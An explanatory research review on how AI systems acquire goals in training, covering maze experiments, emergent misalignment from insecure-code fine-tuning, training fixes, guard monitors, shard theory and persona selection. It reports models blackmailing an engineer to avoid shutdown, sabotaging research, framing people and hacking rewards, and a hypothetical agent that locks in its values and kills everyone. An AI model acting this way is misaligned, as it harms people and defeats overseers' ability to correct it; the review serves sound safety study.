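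The experiments used three maze games. In the first, the cheese was usually in a corner, and in the second it was usually on a dish. In the third, the agent had to collect keys and use them to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible. The test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that kept collecting keys wasted time on keys it didn't need.

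In the corner and key games, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels separated the goals. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. The share needed therefore varies by game, and the 2% in CoinRun was fairly lucky. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded with less. When ACCEL could calculate regret exactly, it was robust in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals, the smallest positive share tested.

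Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible score in each level, which is feasible in a small maze but rarely elsewhere. The practical alternative is to compare the policy's current score with the highest score it has ever achieved in that level. If an agent that wastes time on keys has never opened more than one of three chests, its estimated regret is zero, even though it could have opened two more. In the key game, ACCEL with such estimates did worse than ordinary random training.

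Both methods also need a correct reward in the unusual levels. A maze program can check whether the agent reached the cheese, but a reward model that scores behaviour against human values may be least reliable in unusual situations. If it rewards the wrong action in a rare situation, a policy that acts correctly there will appear to have high regret. The search will then keep returning to that situation, and training on it will remove the correct behaviour.

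### Training solutions to disagree, then choosing one

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) propose a different approach for classifiers, called DivDis. Suppose every labelled picture of a cow has grass behind it, and every labelled camel stands on sand. A classifier could fit these labels perfectly by using either the animal or the background. DivDis tries to learn both classifiers, then uses a few new labels to choose between them.

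DivDis needs a second set of pictures from the new setting, including some cows on sand, but these don't need labels. It trains one network with several output layers, called heads, to minimise

labelling error + λ₁ × mutual information + λ₂ × imbalance

The error is measured on the labelled pictures. Mutual information measures how much one head's answers on the unlabelled pictures reveal about another's. The last term compares each head's mix of answers with an expected mix, which keeps the head from giving the same answer to everything. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much these two terms count.

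Rewarding disagreement wouldn't work as well as minimizing mutual information. Two heads that always contradicted each other could both be using the same feature. Their mutual information would be as high as if they always agreed, because each head's answer would reveal the other's. If cows and camels appear equally often on each background, a head that classifies by animal and a head that classifies by background have zero mutual information, because the background head answers "cow" half the time whichever answer the animal head gives.

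In the second stage, DivDis selects the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, and a person labels a few of them. DivDis then keeps the head that gets the most right. One label for a cow on sand can be enough to choose between two heads. Averaging the heads, as an ordinary ensemble does, would leave that picture undecided.

Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds. In the labelled data, waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. The table gives each method's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background. Each method had two heads or two ensemble members.

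| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, choosing the better member | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The second row shows that extra labels alone weren't enough. The ordinary ensemble had no good member to choose, because separately trained networks tend to learn the same easy feature.

Abe and colleagues found that forcing disagreement often harms large classifiers, but DivDis requires its classifiers to match the labels on familiar pictures and encourages them to differ only on the unlabelled ones. It can still do worse than rival methods. On a set of celebrity photographs where the misleading feature was not perfectly linked to the label, DivDis reached 55.0% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 81.1% for a rival method tuned with group labels and 40.6% for the same rival tuned without them.

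DivDis can't help if the labelled data rule out the intended solution, or if the relevant features always appear together in the unlabelled pictures. Lee and colleagues also studied classifiers rather than agents. A person can easily label a cow on sand, but it may be much harder to say what an agent should do in a situation that no one has considered.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models can learn a much broader lesson than their training examples seem to contain. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the models then began praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

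Two comparison datasets help explain this effect. Training on secure code didn't produce it, and neither, on the original tests, did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request explains the insecure code without assuming bad intent. Without the request, the examples fit both an assistant that writes bad code and one that wishes people harm.

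The effect also occurs with material other than code and in models from several developers. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations caused it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across test questions.

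Mixing in good examples can leave misalignment that ordinary tests miss. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to general questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

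| Share of insecure code in training | Ordinary questions | With the Python instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |

The good conversations taught the model to behave well in ordinary chats, but code remained a cue for bad behaviour. That link stayed almost intact even when only 20% of the data was insecure code. Breaking it would probably require good examples that also contain the cue, just as the CoinRun levels had to include coins away from the wall. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of poisoned data.

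Giving the good examples after the bad ones worked better. After 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the Python instruction. This was still about ten times the rate without the instruction, a difference that a developer would miss by testing only ordinary questions.

### From chats to tasks with tools

The same gap can appear between conversation and agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) found that a model could remain misaligned in some contexts after training on human preferences. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes how standard preference training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

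In tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models, working as a company's agent, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of chats without tools.

Their most direct test of variety kept each user's harmful request and only added tool descriptions and made the system prompts (the background instructions) longer and more varied. The model never needed the tools, and a person was always present. Adding these versions to the simple chats still made the model improve faster on the agentic tests. The gain was small but statistically significant. A plausible explanation is that the original data linked good behaviour with plain chat, and the added tools weakened that link.

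Changing what the training answers contained produced larger gains. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misaligned actions in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, with harmless actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
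| The same kind of data, but more of it | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first additional dataset closely resembled the test and never showed the assistant doing anything harmful, but training on it helped little. The advice dataset resembled the test much less, because the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only had to talk about it. Training on this dataset matched the best result with about 1/28 of the data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

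However, this success depended far more on the quality of the answers than on the choice of situations. Claude had rewritten every answer in the advice data to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out that step, the rate of misaligned actions rose to 19%.

### Teaching the reason behind the examples

Examples can also become less ambiguous if the model first learns the reasons for them. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows this with preferences about cheese. A model that prefers cream cheese to Brie might value affordable things or American things, or might just like cream cheese.

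The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different documents. One set explained the cheese preferences by affordability, and the other explained them by attachment to America. Both copies then trained on the same cheese conversations, which fit either explanation. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability documents preferred affordable options in areas such as art and transport, while the other copy favoured pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

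Li and colleagues then applied the method to the agentic blackmail problem. The documents explained, for example, why fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The researchers then trained the models on simple one-question conversations, with no agentic tasks.

| Model | Before | Example conversations with reasoning | Documents, then example conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
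| Qwen3 32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The figures are rates of misaligned actions. Tools in the training data were therefore not essential, even though adding them had helped Claude. But the documents may help less as the number of examples grows. With up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 approached zero misaligned actions with or without the documents, leaving no measurable difference between the methods on this test.

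In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model write 7,137 pairs of contrasting dilemmas from a description of good behaviour. The dilemmas in each pair were nearly identical but differed in one fact that changed the right answer, such as whether the agent had permission. A model that learned to refuse everything resembling a dangerous request would get one of them wrong, as would a model that always complied.

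After training on these written dilemmas, the model's rate of misaligned actions in the agentic tests fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. When the researchers instead trained the same model on about 15,000 ordinary prompts covering the same subjects, with answers based on the same description of good behaviour, the rate fell to 11.6%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pairing, because the researchers also removed easy dilemmas and checked the answers against criteria written for each one. But it shows that covering the same range of subjects was not enough to get the full benefit.

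Good results on these tests don't mean a model has learned the intended goal in general. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later Claude models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports four more kinds of failure in frontier models working as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. Researchers had to invent new situations to find these failures.

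### When more variety made little difference

Adding more kinds of safety data doesn't always help a model recognise new kinds of failure. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports experiments on guard models, which check other models' behaviour for signs of misalignment. The researchers added examples of several kinds of failure to the guards' training data, then tested the guards on a kind they hadn't seen. More varied data consistently helped the guards detect scheming, but it had little effect on their detection of some other failures and made detection of others worse. A guard trained on many kinds of failure may still lack the feature it needs to recognise a new one.

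Engineers can also encourage variety in a model's answers rather than in its training situations. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises reward, so it can settle on one good answer and neglect others that are equally good. Distribution-matching training aims to give each answer a probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where β sets how strongly reward matters. If three answers have rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and β is 3, their probabilities should be about 49%, 49% and 2%. A reward-maximising policy could always give the first answer and still earn the maximum reward.

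Moral questions often have several defensible answers, so distribution-matching training might seem well suited to them. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared FlowRL, a distribution-matching method, with four reward-maximising methods on MoReBench, a set of moral problems with detailed scoring criteria. One part of MoReBench covers practical dilemmas, and the other tests reasoning within particular ethical theories. Scores can range from −1 to 1.

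| Method | Dilemmas, Qwen2.5 7B | Dilemmas, Llama 3.1 8B | Theories, Qwen2.5 7B | Theories, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

In every comparison, FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO but trailed DAPO. The researchers conclude that distribution matching had no significant advantage over reward maximisation. The large differences among the four reward-maximising methods suggest that other details of training mattered more than whether a method was designed to encourage variety.

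To explain the result, the researchers compared 500 high-scoring answers to each of several moral and mathematical problems. The mathematical answers fell into several groups, while the moral ones clustered around a single approach. In one dilemma, a fashion blogger had to decide whether to praise a poor dress in return for career opportunities. Six answers from three training methods all recommended an honest but constructive review and a private conversation with the brand.

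That similarity may come partly from the scoring. The rewards came from a small model trained to imitate GPT-5's judgments, which agreed with GPT-5 only 69% of the time on the questions about ethical theories. If it scored one standard form of answer highest, every method would teach that form. The study also included only one distribution-matching method and one set of moral problems. It varied the answers a model could give, not the situations it learned from, so it doesn't show whether more varied situations would teach models a more robust standard.

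## How do shard theory and other accounts say values form in training?

The CoinRun and maze experiments show which goals agents ended up with, but not how training produced them. According to shard theory, reward strengthens many separate influences on decisions, each tied to certain contexts. According to the persona selection model, a language model first learns to imitate many characters, and later training as an assistant mostly selects and refines one of them. Steven Byrnes, who studies AI systems modelled on the brain, asks instead how closely an agent's desires come to match its reward.

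For today's language models, the persona selection model has the most evidence behind it. Shard theory's boldest claims, about how separate influences combine in a highly capable agent, remain untested.

### Reward strengthens what came before it

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out shard theory in 2022, in a series of essays on how people come to have values. The theory focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime, according to the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023). *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), uses friendship to illustrate a shard. When a friend smiles, a person's brain produces reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. The person then has those thoughts more readily in similar situations.

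Pope and Turner also give the example of a baby who waves its arms about and happens to get some juice in its mouth. The sugar triggers an inborn reward, which strengthens whatever brain activity came just before, including a crude impulse to reach for a juice pouch. At first the impulse does nothing unless the pouch is in view. Once the child has learned that the fridge contains juice, the same impulse can favour a plan to walk to the kitchen, which Pope and Turner call "bidding" for the plan. If the child also cares about a parent's approval, both shards support asking for juice, but only the juice shard supports snatching a sibling's pouch.

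*Shard Theory* (Udell, 2022) describes a simple shard as a circuit that responds to a cue with a fixed sequence of actions. Such a shard does no planning, and its "bidding" is a metaphor. Larger shards form as simple ones chain together. For example, if crying brings a lollipop close enough to grab, the reward strengthens both the crying and the grabbing. An adult's shards can also influence which values the person will have later. Udell's example is someone who turns down a top law school for fear of becoming more selfish there, even though a lawyer's salary would serve their other goals.

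### "Reward is not the optimisation target"

Most people know that heroin would be intensely rewarding, yet they avoid it, which would be odd if they simply sought reward. According to shard theory, they avoid it because their existing values count against a plan that would replace those values. Turner summarises the general point by saying that reward is not the optimisation target.

Suppose an engineer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the processes active at that moment, which recognise rubbish, grip it and find the bin. It does little to make the robot want the button pressed, unless the robot was already thinking about the button.

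The slogan's conceptual claim is that a reward function is a procedure for changing an agent, not a description of what the agent will want. The CoinRun agent's behavior supports this. The slogan is also a prediction that reinforcement learning usually won't make reward itself an agent's main goal. Reward hacking doesn't refute this prediction. A coding model that copies the expected test answers into its program is exploiting a flaw in the scoring, but it could have learned to do so without caring about the reward signal.

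Turner's argument for the prediction assumed that an agent would acquire other goals before it knew that reward existed. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward could be among the first that training strengthens. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

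### Training an AI to value diamonds

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) applies shard theory to an imaginary training run. The goal is an AI that makes a lot of real diamonds, not one that pursues something that merely accompanied diamonds in training. Diamonds stand in for human values because they are much easier to specify. Turner offers the details as a plausible story, not a forecast.

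The story starts with a model that has learned about the world from a large and varied dataset. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. By this point the model should have an internal concept of a diamond. Engineers now reward it for approaching one. The danger is that it learns to approach gems, shiny things or objects in general, so they add contrasting scenes:

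| What the agent sees | Reward for approaching | Wrong rule the scene weakens |
|---|---|---|
| A diamond | Positive | |
| A sapphire | Negative | Approach gems |
| Five chairs | Negative | Approach objects |
| A white shiny object that isn't a diamond | Negative | Approach shiny things |
| A small object that isn't a diamond | Negative | Approach small things |
| Nothing | None | |

Engineers could also examine the network's internal features and adjust the scenes until only the diamond feature separates the rewarded cases from the penalised ones. They have to do this early, because an agent that understood its training could approach the right objects just to keep its other goals from changing.

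Next, the engineers offer the agent a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five. They reward the gamble, which yields 2.5 diamonds on average, and penalise the safe choice. This pushes the agent to seek more diamonds. The tasks then get harder, from simple walks to chess games and real mazes, and each one ends near a diamond.

These tasks strengthen other influences too. Turner expects the agent to finish with several shards:

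- Diamonds: acquiring them matters in most situations, while seeing them, being near them and producing them matter when the opportunity is close.
- Power: this is also active in most situations, because gaining options and resources helped with many tasks.
- Reward: this is active where reward was once easy to get.
- Games: playing matters when a video game is nearby, and winning matters once the agent is playing.
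- Human approval: this is weak, and active mainly near people in settings like those of early training.

In Turner's story, the diamond shard becomes the strongest because a diamond was present every time the agent received reward. Eventually the agent understands how training changes it. It predicts that caring less about diamonds would lead to fewer diamonds, so it acts to keep its values stable, for example by restoring an earlier version of itself if they shift. The power shard is a particular threat because a new situation could activate it more strongly than training did. The agent also kills everyone, which Turner accepts because the exercise tests only whether engineers can instil a value they chose.

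The shards still interfere with one another. An agent with diamonds nearby might stay to look at them and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. Fetching the 100 first and looking afterwards would serve both shards better. In what Turner calls a "values handshake", the agent settles such conflicts by rewriting itself so that its shards no longer waste one another's opportunities. It ends up with one stable set of aims that applies in every situation. Diamonds dominate this set, but Turner doesn't expect a pure diamond maximiser and thinks one would be very hard to produce.

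Turner lists several open questions, including whether the diamond shard would survive a change in how the agent sees itself. If the agent thinks it is a robot and then discovers that it runs on a server farm, it is unclear what being near a diamond would mean. A commenter on the story questions its reliance on early lessons because each training update changes a large network only slightly, so training may strengthen every explanation that fits the rewards instead of building on whichever came first.

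Other critics argue that a robot rewarded only for reaching diamonds would never learn to think, and that tasks hard enough to teach it to think would also teach it other goals. Turner partly concedes this in his list of shards. The diamond shard is supposed to win because diamonds accompany every reward, but that advantage could be small if seeking power helps with nearly every task.

### Inside a maze-solving network

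In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, supervised by Turner, looked for separate goals inside a real agent. They studied a 3.5-million-parameter network from the earlier maze experiments, trained with the cheese always within the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

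The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split at some square. Always predicting that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model using three distances between the cheese, the corner and the square where the paths split was right 82.4% of the time, making over a third fewer errors. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, so the network was more likely to go to cheese just behind a wall than the walking distance would suggest. The results were mostly similar for more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese in other regions.

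About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of internal numbers) tracked the cheese's position. To find out whether these channels affected behaviour, the researchers replaced their numbers with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at the dividing square changed in 40% of 200 cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

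The researchers could also redirect the network by raising one of its 32,768 activations at this stage. The network then often went to the spot matching the altered activation and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for spots far from the route to the top-right corner. Altering all 11 channels helped slightly, raising the average probability of the moves towards the chosen spot from 0.647 to 0.695 in mid-sized mazes. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's position.

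In another experiment, the researchers recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting the difference, or "cheese vector", from the activations often made the network behave as though the cheese were absent, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar "top-right vector" drew the network towards the top-right corner, but subtracting it had no effect. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects.

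These results fit shard theory's picture of separate influences that depend on context. They don't show bidding, because the researchers didn't trace how the network weighs the cheese against the corner. A single rule, such as heading for the top right unless cheese is close, could also describe the network's behaviour. The experiment doesn't test the later stages of the diamond story, in which an agent plans, understands its own training and reconciles its values.

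### Missing instructions and inherited values

Plans like the diamond story depend on steps that nobody yet knows how to carry out, as Steiner (2023) argues in *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters*. Someone must choose the tasks, their order and the reward signal, and the theory doesn't say how. Its defenders can reply that values may form so reliably that most reasonable choices would work. That is possible, but it needs evidence beyond a plausible story. The maze network, for instance, learned to value a corner that nobody had meant to reward.

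In applying shard theory to humans, Pope and Turner argue that genes can't directly specify a fear of death, because where a person's brain will store the concept of death can't be predicted from genes. Genes can specify simple rewards, such as the one for sugar, and people must learn the rest. One objection to this account is that twin studies find political attitudes and many other values to be partly heritable. Defenders reply that mathematical ability is heritable too, although probably no gene encodes mathematics. Genes may affect how brain regions learn or how they are first connected.

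The reply is reasonable, because heritability measures how much of the variation between people is associated with genetic differences, which doesn't show whether genes specify a particular value. But if inherited learning settings help shape human values, people are a less reliable guide to what artificial networks without those settings will learn.

Udell also notes that people often get better with age at recognising which past actions were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without any new reward or punishment. Shard theory has no good explanation for this, since the brain's inborn reward system shouldn't improve with age.

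### Choosing a character

Shard theory grew out of thinking about babies and agents that learn by acting. Language models instead start by learning to predict text. To continue a story about two rivals for a job, for example, a model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that learning to predict text teaches a model to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional villains and AI systems. In their account, later training selects and refines one of these, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with.

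On this account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. If the model learns to answer question x with y, it becomes more like a character who would give that answer. This would explain why training on unrequested insecure code led to emergent misalignment. Descriptions can also be evidence. Researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it used German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so.

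Some of the evidence comes from odd behaviour. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from discussions of dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that any part of Claude's later training encouraged that goal. But any model trained on human text might repeat such phrases, so these examples are fairly weak evidence.

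Measurements inside models are more persuasive. In versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment, researchers found a feature that strongly controlled the bad behaviour and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Another team found an internal direction that separates the Assistant from other characters and already existed before assistant training. Marks and colleagues caution that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

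They are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. On one extreme view, the underlying network has aims of its own and only plays the Assistant. On the other, the network only runs the simulation, and every goal belongs to a simulated character. One of their tests gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's unfinished message, in which a coin flip would decide between a dice problem and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the pretrained model typically gave the two results about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text in the user's voice, which is hard to explain if they influence only the Assistant's replies.

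The account could also become less accurate with longer reinforcement learning. Networks trained from scratch have mastered Go without any human characters to imitate, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour without such imitation. Still, Marks and colleagues didn't find the account any less useful for predicting behaviour during 2025, when the amount of reinforcement learning grew substantially.

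### Do different characters share one sense of preference?

If one network can play many characters, each character might have its own machinery for preferences, or they might share some. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000. They used these choices to calculate how much each model favoured each task, then looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that predicted the results. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual preferences was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

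The direction also controlled Gemma's choices. Adding it to the text of one task and subtracting it from the text of the other made Gemma pick the first task about 99% of the time. Reversing the change lowered the rate to about 1%, while a random direction of the same size had no effect.

The researchers then told Gemma to play an evil character, whose preferences were slightly negatively correlated with the Assistant's (−0.15). Yet the direction they had found using only the Assistant predicted the evil character's preferences with a correlation of 0.24. Harmless tasks scored higher than harmful ones on this direction under the Assistant, but lower under the evil character. Across six prompted characters, steering with the same direction moved the chance of choosing a task from about 5% to about 95%.

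The characters therefore seem to share some of the machinery that represents a task as preferred, though which tasks are preferred depends partly on the character. But a correlation of 0.24 is low, so this shared direction doesn't account for much of the evil character's preferences. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underneath all the characters, which we might expect to see if the network had its own aims and was only acting. The results are also compatible with shard theory, because competing bids from shards need some common scale, but the experiment didn't look for separate shards.

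Strengthening the shared direction made the evil character more evil but did not measurably make the Assistant more evil. A monitor for bad behaviour built around one character may therefore give misleading results when the same direction is active in another.

### Shaping desires too little or too much

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes (2025) considers a future kind of AI with two learning processes, like those Byrnes attributes to the brain. One learns how the world works, as when a person learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other adjusts desires to match reward, as when enjoying a new activity changes what a person wants.

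The longer training adjusts an AI's desires, the better they fit the reward, including its mistakes. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. For example, an AI rewarded for positive human feedback might eventually want to force people to give that feedback. Stopping the adjustment avoids some of these problems but can leave the AI with desires that are still wrong. In these terms, goal misgeneralisation results from too little adjustment, and reward hacking results from adjustments that make the desires worse.

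Stopping at a fixed time won't work if training teaches the wrong lesson first. An AI may learn not to get caught misleading people before it learns not to mislead them, because people get annoyed as a direct result of catching it. Byrnes therefore looks at ways to block only some updates. Human compassion may work this way. In his account, inborn detectors for faces and voices help people learn to care about others, but this learning pauses when nobody is present, so people can wrong an absent friend without gradually learning that it is fine.

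The AI in Turner's diamond story blocks updates to its own desires once it becomes able to. This preserves whatever it values at that point, which may vary with the order of training or even the random seed.

Freezing a desire also doesn't settle what it means in new circumstances. Suppose an AI wants human flourishing, and a new technology improves some things people associate with flourishing but damages others. People can consult their social instincts about such a case, but Byrnes worries that an AI without those instincts would make blatant mistakes. A commenter on the essay points out that models such as Claude Opus can already reason about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions from text and later training. The commenter also notes that human instincts did not stop most people from accepting slavery for much of history.

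### What should more variety do?

Suppose engineers train an assistant on ten kinds of task, each with its own reward. According to the persona selection model, the result depends on the character that the rewarded behaviour suggests. The rewards reinforce one another if one competent and honest person would behave well in all ten tasks, but the character may become incoherent if the rewarded behaviours suggest incompatible traits. Marks and colleagues suspect something like this happened when Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It reasoned that the sum was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then reversed itself. They suggest that the model represented the Assistant both as knowledgeable and as inclined to answer "no" to simple arithmetic questions.

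Even a single reward could teach the model to play several characters. If engineers rewarded only user engagement, the model might learn to play whichever character each user found most engaging, even though none of them had engagement as a goal.

The persona selection model also predicts that stories and descriptions can change an assistant's values without any new tasks. In one experiment, adding more descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved ones made it behave worse. The success of Anthropic's small advice dataset also fits this account, because the advice showed what kind of character the assistant was.

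On Byrnes's account, training an agent in more varied situations should bring its desires closer to the reward in more of those situations. That would correct some wrong goals but also give the agent more chances to discover errors in the reward. Using ten rewards would help only if their combination were harder to exploit than a single reward.

Shard theory predicts that training on ten rewards will produce many shards, most of them tied to particular tasks. Udell expects that anything the agent can represent will gain some lasting influence if it helps even slightly to obtain reward. Varied data should help most when the agent sees contrasts like the one between the diamond and the sapphire early in training. The broadest shard should form around whatever the tasks have in common.

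In the diamond story, that common element was a diamond, because the engineers put one at the end of every task. Ordinary training tasks may have little in common except that something scores them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes agents whose only goal is to do whatever training selects for, such as obtaining reward. That goal applies in every context, so varied training might strengthen it more than it strengthens any goal tied to one kind of task.

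Engineers could test this by letting an agent choose between finishing a task without reward and getting the reward without finishing it. If Turner is right, agents from ordinary reinforcement learning will usually finish the task. If Redwood Research's argument is right, agents with more varied training should take the reward more often.

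## Would a mind with many partial values be less brittle than one with a single goal?

A mind with many partial values could probably survive small, unrelated flaws in some of them. Variety would help much less if the values shared a flaw, or if one group of values came to control most decisions. The debate relies mainly on argument, because no experiment has yet tested an agent that understands its own values and can change them.

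### The fragility of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that human value has several parts, and that losing just one of them could leave the future almost worthless. Yudkowsky imagines three minds that each lack one part:

- A mind without boredom finds one excellent experience and replays it forever.
- A mind that wants pleasant feelings, but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, feels that it is making discoveries and helping friends while doing neither.
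- A mind that doesn't value conscious experience makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible.

Only some losses would be this serious. According to *In Praise of Boredom*, losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would eliminate most of the future's expected value.

Yudkowsky argues that a very intelligent mind wouldn't necessarily get bored, because an efficient agent explores only while exploring is useful, then keeps repeating the best option it has found. Humans evolved to want novelty for its own sake, and other minds needn't share that desire.

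Whether one missing value ruins the rest depends on how the values combine. Suppose a future has ten good features, each rated from 0 to 10, and an AI that ignores one of them achieves 10 on nine and 0 on the last. That future is worth 90 out of 100 if its worth is the sum of the ratings, but zero if its worth is their product. Yudkowsky's examples work like products, since a discovery that nobody experiences seems to lose nearly all its worth, not just a tenth.

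The thesis also assumes strong optimisation. A mind without boredom does little harm if it can't reshape much of the world.

### Values that steer the search

Alex Turner replies in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022) that arguments like this are about the wrong kind of mind, an agent that scores every plan it can imagine and carries out the one with the highest score. Such an agent will find any bad plan that its scoring overrates, so the scoring has to be almost perfect. In Turner's account, values influence what an agent does and thinks next. They steer its search for plans, but the agent isn't searching for the plan that maximises them, so they can have flaws.

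Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about her judgment of how hard he is working. If he cares about her judgment, he gains from anything that impresses her, so she would have to see through every trick he could think of. He has no reason to look for tricks if he cares about working hard.

The policies in the reward-model experiments were in the first boy's position, because training rewarded them for whatever the reward models scored highly. Those experiments therefore don't refute Turner or show that engineers can produce the second boy.

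Turner also argues that a value can survive losing some of its parts. A person's love of candy might consist of thousands of small influences, one of which makes them salivate when they hear the word "candy". Without that one, they would still love candy. But their concept of candy must stay roughly intact. If it were swapped for the concept of flowers, they would eat flowers when hungry. The influences must also be active in enough situations, though a known failure in one situation may be manageable. Turner's example is a kind man who becomes abusive only in a particular holiday home, so he stays away from it.

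The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that removing a single piece of human value can be catastrophic, as the boredom case suggests. But he and Turner may be thinking of pieces of very different sizes. The salivation reflex has thousands of substitutes, while boredom may have none. Having many partial values makes a mind less fragile only if some of them can substitute for others.

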